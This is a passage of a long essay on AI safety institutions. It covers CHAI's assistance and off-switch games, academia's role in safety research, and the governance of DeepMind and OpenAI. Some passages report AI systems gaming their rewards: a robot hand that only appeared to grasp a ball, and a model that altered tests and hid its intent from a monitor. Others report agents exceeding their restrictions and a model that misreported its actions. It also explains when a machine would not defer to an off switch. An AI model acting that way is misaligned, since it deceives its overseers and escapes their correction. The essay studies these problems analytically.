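Stuart Russell was concerned about how computer scientists define their subject. Engineers normally give a machine an objective and make the machine as good as possible at achieving it. If they choose the wrong objective, a more capable machine will do more harm, and it may not be easy to switch off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so even a machine with a harmless task has a reason to keep itself running. He founded CHAI in 2016 to develop machines that try to give people what they want while remaining unsure what that is.

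Open Philanthropy initially granted CHAI just over $5.5 million for five years, and later added more than $12 million. Russell brought in professors from Cornell and Michigan as well as Berkeley. CHAI fitted its surroundings better than FHI did because its members were mostly computer scientists and wrote papers for the conferences where computer scientists make their careers.

### How an assistance game works

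CHAI's main idea appeared in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for working out what someone wants by watching what they do. The paper turned it into a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, the person's action, the robot's action and a description of the person's preferences, written θ:

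R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ)

The person knows θ, while the robot starts out knowing only how probable each possible θ is. Because they share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though nobody has programmed in either behaviour.

Imagine that Ann has a kitchen robot, and it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she wants tea and a 50 percent chance that she wants coffee. It sees her take down the teapot. If she does this 90 percent of the time when she wants tea, and 30 percent of the time when she wants coffee, the probability that she wants tea rises to

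(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75 percent.

Now suppose Ann knows the robot is watching and decides to touch the teapot only when she wants tea. If she touches it, the robot can now be certain that she wants tea. To interpret one action correctly, the robot has to know what Ann would have done in other circumstances. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the person's whole strategy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. It is also a practical difficulty, because real people do not follow strategies that a robot can look up.

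### The off-switch example

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot has three choices. It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce what it plans to do and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

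Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. The person knows which is true.

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the person will stop the action exactly when it would hurt her. The robot's objective is her good, so it has reason to let her stop it when she thinks she should, even without a separate goal of obeying the off switch.

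Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this more generally. If U is the value of the action and the person always chooses correctly, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is the smaller of two numbers:

E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

E means the average value and P the probability. The left expression is the advantage of waiting over switching off (6 in the example), and the right one is the advantage of waiting over acting at once (4). Neither can be negative, and both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

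The Berkeley team's approach improved on an earlier attempt by giving a machine a positive reason, at least in theory, to leave its off switch alone. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two others, including Armstrong of FHI, had tried to alter a machine's goal so that it would accept being switched off. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

### When the result fails

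The robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. If it is 99 percent sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. If it is certain, waiting has no advantage.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example, waiting is now worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e,

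which beats acting at once only if e is below 0.4. For the robot that is 99 percent sure, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, and the person must be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. With these payoffs, the robot defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it expects to make itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people are less likely to err when more is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability.

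Sometimes we would want this. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. But the same reasoning would lead a machine that is confident and wrong to ignore an adult, which is when people most need the switch to work.

Asking may also reduce the payoff. If interrupting the person reduces it by 5, waiting in the original example is worth only 1, and the robot does better by acting. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results hold only if getting people's feedback doesn't reduce the payoff.

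Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found a more troubling exception, in which the machine has information that the person lacks. They imagine someone who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

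| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person has to decide without knowing what kind of code it has. On version 1.0 the average result is −1, so she says no. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she says yes. The average over all four cases is

(0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by running the old code without asking and asking only about the new code. The person answers as before, and the average becomes

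(3 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking even a perfectly rational person. This does her little harm when the worst outcome is a failed deletion. But a superintelligence might have far more information than anyone supervising it, and so many more such reasons not to ask. If it could tell the person everything it had observed, she could safely make every decision herself. Partial remedies are less dependable, since Garber and colleagues showed that giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make the machine defer less often.

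Another problem for a machine that serves many people is that they may try to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting in which people first show a robot what they like through their choices, and the robot then tries to maximise everyone's total reward. Someone who mildly prefers one option might pretend to want it badly. The paper explores how far people would be discouraged from pretending if they had to live with the worse choices they made while doing so. Yudkowsky had faced a similar problem in combining everyone's wishes, but he assumed that a superintelligence could see through the pretence.

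All of these models also assume that engineers can build a machine whose only aim is to serve people. Companies do not know how to guarantee that in the systems they train today, so an off-switch theorem cannot by itself make a frontier model safe. Engineers can still use it as a target, and as a warning that a machine's certainty about its goals is dangerous.

CHAI deserves credit for working openly. It published a simple model with explicit assumptions, which other researchers then relaxed one by one. Some of the results most damaging to the model came from CHAI itself. Outsiders could not test the research that MIRI kept private from 2018 in this way.

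Russell still directs the centre, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, from July 2026, shows that researchers are still working on assistance games. CHAI's former students have taken its ideas to other kinds of employer. Dylan Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, Rohin Shah joined DeepMind's safety team, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a research nonprofit.

### How much ordinary academics contribute

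FHI and CHAI are unusual because both set out to work on advanced AI. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, argued that other academics' unintended contribution to AI safety was at least of the same order as that of the small community of dedicated safety researchers. He included FHI, CHAI and the safety teams at companies in that community.

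He started with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He then estimated what share of their work helps with the long-term problem:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that makes systems more capable, and CS is the part of that work that also makes present systems safer. S is the share that is directly about the safety of present systems. SL is the part of all this short-term safety work that will also help with much more advanced AI. For example, making an image classifier robust to noise is useful both to the company selling it and to people who worry about safety. Leech counted each unit of this work as 80 percent less effective than work aimed directly at the long-term problem.

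As an illustration, suppose C is 80 percent, CS 5 percent, S 5 percent and SL 10 percent. The relevant share is then 0.9 percent, or 810 of 90,000 academics. After the 80 percent discount, they are equivalent to 162 dedicated researchers. For comparison, Leech cited a review of the field in 2019 that covered about 110 researchers. But nobody has measured SL, and because it appears in both halves of the formula, the result is proportional to it. If SL is 1 percent, the estimate falls from 162 researchers to 16.

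Leech's estimate leaves out industry and some of academia's advantages. Universities have many more senior people who can train juniors, and professors influence policy and hundreds of students. Leech was very confident that academics made a notable contribution but had little confidence in his numbers.

One commenter thought dedicated researchers did about 70 percent of the valuable work, which would make the 80 percent discount much too small. The commenter pointed out that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, and had then named two from dedicated researchers in 2019 alone that he considered more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just the ones he had come across. They included inverse reinforcement learning, on which CHAI built its whole approach, so ordinary academic work supplied at least one important starting point.

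Another commenter objected that much academic AI research speeds up capabilities at least as much as safety. This seriously weakens the estimate, because Leech counted the safety benefits of such work without subtracting any harm from faster progress. A third commenter, who worked on medical AI, believed that over 90 percent of research on explaining AI decisions revealed very little about how the models work. Leech later wrote of his post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound." The argument shows that counting only dedicated researchers misses something, but it can't establish how much.

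### The 2022 debate about academia

In 2022 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, argued that the field relied too heavily on independent researchers and needed to become a respected academic subject. It argued that the public relies on academia to tell knowledge from quackery, and that peer review makes researchers offer concrete solutions to concrete problems instead of general ideas. Beginners, it added, would get better mentoring at universities than they could find alone. The post accepted that universities are slow and bureaucratic and that their peer review is often poor.

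Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this conflated four different claims. He said nobody disputed that academics should do more good safety research, but it didn't follow that donors should stop funding nonprofits and independent researchers, because some projects suit universities and others are a terrible fit. A university is also a poor place for a talented person without the right degrees, unlike a professor who already has a job there.

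Byrnes also agreed with efforts to improve safety research inside universities, but thought the details of each plan mattered. He said a donor can judge a project led by a particular professor, such as Russell. If the donor instead endows a professorship in AI safety, the university may spend the money on whatever its professors were already doing and call it "AGI safety" in the press release. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Byrnes said everyone would like the field to become a normal science with agreed problems and methods, but "you can't just wish that into existence".

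The post's author agreed that people should choose the best home for each project case by case. The experiences of CHAI and FHI suggest that Byrnes was right to look at details. Open Philanthropy funded both. At CHAI it backed a computer scientist with a clear programme that his colleagues could recognise as computer science. At Oxford it gave a broadly similar amount to an institute that its faculty found difficult to run, and much of the money went unused.

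The argument over publication was harder to settle. One critic in the discussion thought academics would choose problems they could finish quickly on existing systems, because they need papers, and would avoid the slower work of understanding what makes alignment difficult. Academia might take a hundred years to solve the problem, the critic thought, but people needed an answer in ten. The author replied that some of this distortion was worth accepting, since the field could barely measure its progress. MIRI's private research gives both views some support, because MIRI could spend years on it but left others little they could use.

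Universities do not automatically have the advantage on clearly defined problems either. Another comment gave the example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the individual parts of a neural network do. The problem had been well defined for at least two years, yet most of the progress had come from Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. One reply was that university researchers had made most of the important advances in explaining models' decisions more generally, such as the SHAP and LIME methods. But these methods estimate how much each input affected a decision, not how the model reached it.

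### Working without the largest models

A commenter on Leech's post suggested that academics would struggle to work on the newest methods because they lacked compute and data. More recent evidence supports this worry. Companies now build nearly all notable models, and Bengio and colleagues found that these companies often give outside testers only limited access.

This hurts experimental research much more than theory. Proving a theorem about an off switch doesn't require a supercomputer, and Garber and colleagues found their exception with a table of four numbers. But testing whether a frontier model would behave like the robot in the theorem requires access to the model. Academics can experiment on models that anyone may download, but their findings may not hold for the strongest models, which companies usually don't offer for download. Government grants can buy some compute, but they don't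 oblige companies to give grantees access to their models.

Professors can get closer access to the models by also working for a company. Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote the 2016 off-switch paper, listed both Berkeley and OpenAI as affiliations. Such arrangements can give a university group knowledge it would otherwise lack, but the professor gives up some of the independence that makes their judgement of a company's model valuable.

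## DeepMind and OpenAI: companies founded with promises about safety

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI worried about what a careless builder of advanced AI might do, and concluded that they should build it themselves. That took more money than donors would give, so both companies accepted large investors and tried to limit those investors' power over safety. DeepMind relied on a promise from its buyer, while OpenAI relied on a charity that controlled the company.

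### DeepMind's first investors and the sale to Google

In August 2010, Demis Hassabis told the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that he wanted to build "AGI" (Hodson, *DeepMind and Google*). Peter Thiel helped to pay for the Summit, and according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met him there and won his backing. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect the two men and with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders.

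Jaan Tallinn, another donor to the Singularity Institute, also invested. In a comment on the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. So people who worried about AI helped DeepMind get started, but a 1 percent shareholder has little say in what happens to a company later.

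Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for more than $500 million. As part of the deal, the founders asked Google to promise that it would set up an ethics board to oversee the technology and that nobody would use DeepMind's work for military or intelligence purposes. Later press reports, which relied on an unnamed source, described a contract that gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

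Outsiders could not check any of this. Over three years, the Guardian repeatedly asked both companies who sat on the board, what it discussed and whether it had met. The only answer on the record came in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal and its discussions were confidential. A secret board might still have restrained Google, but outsiders could not have known if it stopped meeting, so the promise gave the public very little assurance.

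### The failed bid for independence

DeepMind's leaders seem to have wanted firmer protection too, because they spent years negotiating for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on how the talks ended. DeepMind had proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, called off the negotiations in late April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

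Alphabet's decision made commercial sense. It had bought DeepMind and was still covering its losses, which reached £477 million in 2019, and a nonprofit could not have repaid Alphabet. DeepMind's founders had no way to insist, because they had given up their only leverage when they sold the company.

Google then merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023. In February 2025 it revised its public principles to remove a 2018 commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Google to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years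 on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June after months of arguing against the deal inside the company. A group of London staff began campaigning to unionise, but Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily.

The Pentagon agreement appears to conflict with the 2014 promise about military use. But Google has never published the terms of the sale, so outsiders can't tell whether it broke them, renegotiated them or let them expire.

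Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations, works in California and reports directly to Google's chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing independence. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy. That may be true of daily work, but Google can withdraw the autonomy it grants. Hassabis has asked for a standards body within the US government, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers, to oversee frontier companies.

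### What DeepMind's safety researchers produced

DeepMind did good safety research despite its weak ethics board. In 2017 its researchers worked with OpenAI's on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which became a basis for how companies train chatbots. In the paper's method, a person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A program learns from these choices to predict which behaviour people will prefer, and the robot learns to do what the program predicts they will prefer. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips this way, although backflips are hard to specify in code. It needed about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

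The same project showed a problem with the method. A simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera instead, and people rewarded it because it looked as if it was grasping the ball. A more capable system has more ways to look good to someone who cannot follow what it is doing.

Much of DeepMind's later alignment work is about this problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, sets out two lines of defence. The first is to train models well, using AI to help people judge work that they could not judge alone. The second is to limit what a misaligned model can do, through monitoring and restricted access, since the training may have failed. DeepMind researchers tested a form of the first in 2024 by having two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers while a weaker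 model judged. The judge did better after hearing a debate than after hearing one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Compared with no advice at all, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but otherwise often made little difference.

The team has also published findings that counted against its own research. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a free set of tools meant to break a model's internal activity into concepts people can recognise. In March 2025 it reported that such tools did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and that it was giving them lower priority. Publishing this result saved other researchers effort. The founders hoped to get both research funding and a say over what the company sells and to whom. DeepMind's record shows that a large company can pay for open and useful alignment research while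 giving its researchers no say over those sales.

### OpenAI under a charity's control

OpenAI's founders took more care over legal control than DeepMind's did. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started it as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly because they did not want Google to be the only company near AGI. Its legal structure has changed twice since then.

| From | Legal form | Who appoints the company's board | Who gets the profits |
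|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Charity | The charity's own board | Nobody |
| 2019 | Capped-profit company under the charity | The charity's board | Investors and staff up to a cap, then the charity |
| 2025 | Public benefit corporation under the charity, now a foundation | The foundation's board | All shareholders in proportion, including the foundation |

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, he proposed in early 2018 to take control of it, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board.

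OpenAI's founders still needed far more money than donors were providing. In 2019 they created a company that could sell shares but limited what shareholders could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the charity. Someone who invested $10 million, for example, could get back up to $1 billion. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which was the case the founders worried about. Microsoft became the main investor. According to The Decoder, Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly has a claim to roughly 49 percent of the profits.

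The charity's directors still formally controlled everything. They had no duty to the investors and could dismiss the chief executive. Some staff were already unhappy with OpenAI's direction, and several left to found Anthropic in 2021.

### The dismissal that lasted five days

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also had a financial reason, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back as chief executive within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed.

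Helen Toner, one of the three, later said that Altman had withheld information for years, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm blamed a breakdown in trust, found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a charity can stop a dangerous product, because the old board was not trying to stop one.

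It does show how limited the charity's control was when most of the staff opposed it. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make hundreds of engineers keep working, and Microsoft could have rebuilt much of OpenAI without the directors. They also weakened their position by explaining so little. A board with documented safety reasons for opposing a product might have kept more of the staff on its side, though it would still have faced the threat of resignations from those who disagreed.

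### The foundation and its 26 percent

In December 2024, OpenAI's leaders then planned to make the charity a rich shareholder with no authority over the company. Built In's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Era Begins. Can It Stay True to Its Mission?* describes a fierce backlash. Critics, including former employees and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are responsible for making charities in those states keep to their purposes. OpenAI abandoned the full split in May 2025. That September its chairman, Bret Taylor, confirmed that the charity would have both control and shares, which he expected to be worth over $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*).

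OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025 and describes the terms in *Our structure*. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26 percent of a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft has roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors have the remaining 47 percent. A warrant replaced the old cap on profits. It gives the foundation a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and Fortune (2025) noted that this includes any AGI that an independent panel has verified.

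The foundation's power comes from special voting rights, which allow it alone to appoint the company's directors and replace them at any time. Without such rights, other shareholders could normally outvote a 26 percent holder. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the company and can halt the release of a model. Under the terms that the attorneys general obtained, the company's directors must also disregard shareholders' financial interests when making safety and security decisions.

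These powers are stronger than any DeepMind's founders secured, but the foundation and the company have almost the same directors. The foundation began with eight directors, seven of whom also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. OpenAI promised that within a year one more director would serve only on the foundation's board, and it defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. The overlap does avoid that, but it also means that most of the foundation's directors are judging their own conduct when they review what the company's directors have done.

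The foundation's wealth creates another difficulty. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the chairman welcomes the link between the company's success and the money available for good works. But if halting a release cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose about $13 billion, more than half of the $25 billion it has committed to spend.

That commitment covers health, including data for medical research and funding for scientists, and "AI resilience", which Taylor compares to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. The announcement does not divide the money between the two or set a date for spending it. Resilience also covers much more than alignment, and would include, for example, a programme to protect hospitals from AI-assisted hackers. The $25 billion is therefore a poor measure of what the foundation will spend on safety research.

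The law does not require the OpenAI Foundation to spend its money quickly. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, which would be $6.5 billion on assets of $130 billion. Public charities have no such minimum, and *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, an analysis by the legal scholar Aprill, explains why the foundation still counts as one.

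### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity". According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, OpenAI argued that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit and that advanced AI costs too much for a nonprofit to build.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims the same day, 18 May 2026 (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The jurors decided that any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022. Gonzalez Rogers told the court that there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", DW reported. Musk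 called the result a technicality and promised to appeal.

Musk was right at least that the jury had not answered his main question, whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. Fortune (2026) also pointed this out. Musk was an awkward person to raise the question, since he had tried to take control of OpenAI himself and now owns a competitor, but that has no bearing on whether his complaint was sound. The attorneys general had much more effect than he did. They got specific changes to the restructuring a few months before the trial, without anyone having to prove that Musk had lost money he gave for a different purpose.

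### Superalignment and the promised 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI made its best-known promise about research when it announced a new team called Superalignment and said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the team's work. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind, would lead the team. It aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling a superintelligence. It planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person and then have many copies of that AI do most of the work.

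The pledge was weak from the start because it covered only 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023. OpenAI was buying compute quickly, and if its total grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2 percent of the new total. That amount was still far more than any university had.

The team's main paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, December 2023), examined whether people could train a machine that knows more than they do. Nobody had a superhuman model to test, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

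1. Train a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, on the correct answers to a task.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train a strong model, GPT-4, on those labels.
4. Compare it with a GPT-4 that learned from correct answers.

If the strong student merely copied its teacher, it would do no better than the teacher. The researchers measured how much of the difference it made up:

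performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the GPT-4 model trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 percent right, the student gets 75 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or half the gap.

Half is roughly what the researchers found on a range of language tasks. GPT-4 had already learned a lot about these subjects from reading, so the weak labels served mainly to show it which task people wanted done. They then changed the training so that the student was partly rewarded for sticking to its own confident answers when it disagreed with the teacher:

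loss = (1 − α) × (disagreement with the teacher) + α × (disagreement with its own best guess)

Training minimizes the loss, and α sets how much weight the student's own predictions get. Training with this loss raised the recovered share to nearly 80 percent on the language tasks. In the example above, the student would now score 84 percent.

The result was much worse on the task closest to real alignment training, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The student typically recovered only about 10 percent of the gap there. The paper also gave two reasons the analogy might fail in practice. A superhuman model might easily predict human errors and learn to reproduce them, whereas GPT-2's errors may have been harder for GPT-4 to predict. GPT-4 had also read many human examples of the tasks in the experiment, and no such examples would exist for tasks beyond human ability.

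The study was a useful start, and a company was the natural place for it because hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 in 2023. It supports the case for company-led research quite well, as an example of what researchers can do with full access to a frontier model. The team also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers.

### The end of the team and what followed it

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for compute, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". The journalist Jeremy Kahn, citing people who knew the team's work, reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20 percent and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for compute. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work among its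 other research groups. Altman agreed that the company had "a lot more to do". Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company.

Spreading the work out has some merit, because a separate safety team can end up with no influence on the people who train the main models. But the pledge had promised compute to a named team, which made it possible to notice when OpenAI did not keep it. After the reorganisation, outsiders could not easily tell how much compute went to alignment, or who at OpenAI was responsible for asking about it.

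The same month, reporters found that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. This gave the people best able to judge OpenAI's promises a large financial reason to keep quiet. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements.

Later teams did not last long. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over alignment research after Leike, left for Anthropic in August 2024. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team that October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI formed a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026, and the team's head became the company's "chief futurist".

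The research still continued. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, such as by altering the tests instead of fixing the code. The model worked through problems in written steps, where it often wrote that it intended to cheat. A second model that read these steps caught far more cheating than one that saw only the finished actions. When the researchers penalised the first model for writing down such intentions, it still cheated in many cases but stopped mentioning it. They advised developers to leave the written reasoning alone, even if some of it is ugly, because changing it this way would remove a good means of catching misbehaviour.

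Superalignment failed mostly because OpenAI wasn't committed enough to it, and nobody had the power to make the company hand over the compute it had promised. OpenAI had researchers who could do the work and models to do it on, and it kept producing useful results after the team was gone.

### The 2026 pauses and the model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision in 2026 to stop training and testing its most capable models, so that it could work on safety and security, is harder for its critics to dismiss because it gave up something of commercial value. The decision followed two incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that should have been isolated. The outside evaluator METR later investigated. In September, another agent got through a gap in the company's restrictions during a training task and queried a public chatbot.

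Days later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the cancellation was separate from the pause and that it hoped to train future models from the same base.

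The cancellation is good evidence that internal tests can stop a product, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a large loss for safety. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so customers still had a very strong model to pay for. Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business and said the model would not have been good for users. If so, an ordinary software company might have made the same choice. The decision would be harder if customers loved a model that safety researchers thought was dangerous.

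The pauses also came after incidents, and OpenAI decided on its own when to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the procedure the company had adopted by November. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Under this procedure, the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and the foundation's safety committee may oversee them. A requirement would protect the public better, because the committee is most useful when managers would prefer not to consult it.

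On 28 September, the day of the cancellation, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Before a nuclear plant starts up, for example, its operator might have to show that the reactor will cool down if a pump fails, that a second pump will start, and that tests support both claims. An inspector can challenge any step. OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its draft covers technical safeguards, working practices and how to investigate a model that misbehaves.

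This puts the check earlier than a pre-release review, which makes sense after incidents during testing and training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they may not become as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each more capable model behaves in new ways. Zvi thought the proposal might not be enough even if OpenAI carried it out in full, but that it would be "miles ahead" of current practice. He also praised the cancellation, but thought it was a bad sign that it had been necessary.

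### What OpenAI concluded from the cost of pausing

OpenAI has concluded that it should not have to do this alone. In its 30 November post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they cite the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards, under which a cautious company would not fall behind. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and they ask other developers to say the same.

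Under the proposal, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are good enough each time its models cross an agreed threshold. At the first threshold, it would have to show that it can reliably monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually came next, then

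perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)<sup>−1/n</sup>.

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of (1/16)<sup>−1/2</sup> = 4, which means its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Perplexity is an attractive measure because it falls fairly smoothly as models improve, so regulators or rival companies could see when a model was approaching a threshold.

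Perplexity has serious defects as a basis for rules, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged two of them. Values from different companies are hard to compare, and perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous without getting closer to the threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. It also notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

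OpenAI's argument about competition is fair, and its critics have often made it themselves, but competition does not explain everything in its record. OpenAI could still have given the Superalignment team the 20 percent of compute it had publicly promised, and it could have let former employees speak. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. If members can ignore that body as easily as OpenAI ignored its compute promise, it will help mainly by making broken promises easier to see.

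## Anthropic and the argument for doing safety research inside a leading company

In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which they presented as a more safety-conscious alternative. They also knew a lot about making AI more powerful. In 2019 several of them had worked out "scaling laws", which show how predictably a model improves with size and training data, and the team had then led the training of GPT-3. Anthropic justifies its existence by arguing that people who want to make such systems safe need to work on the most powerful ones.

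### From safety donors to the stock market

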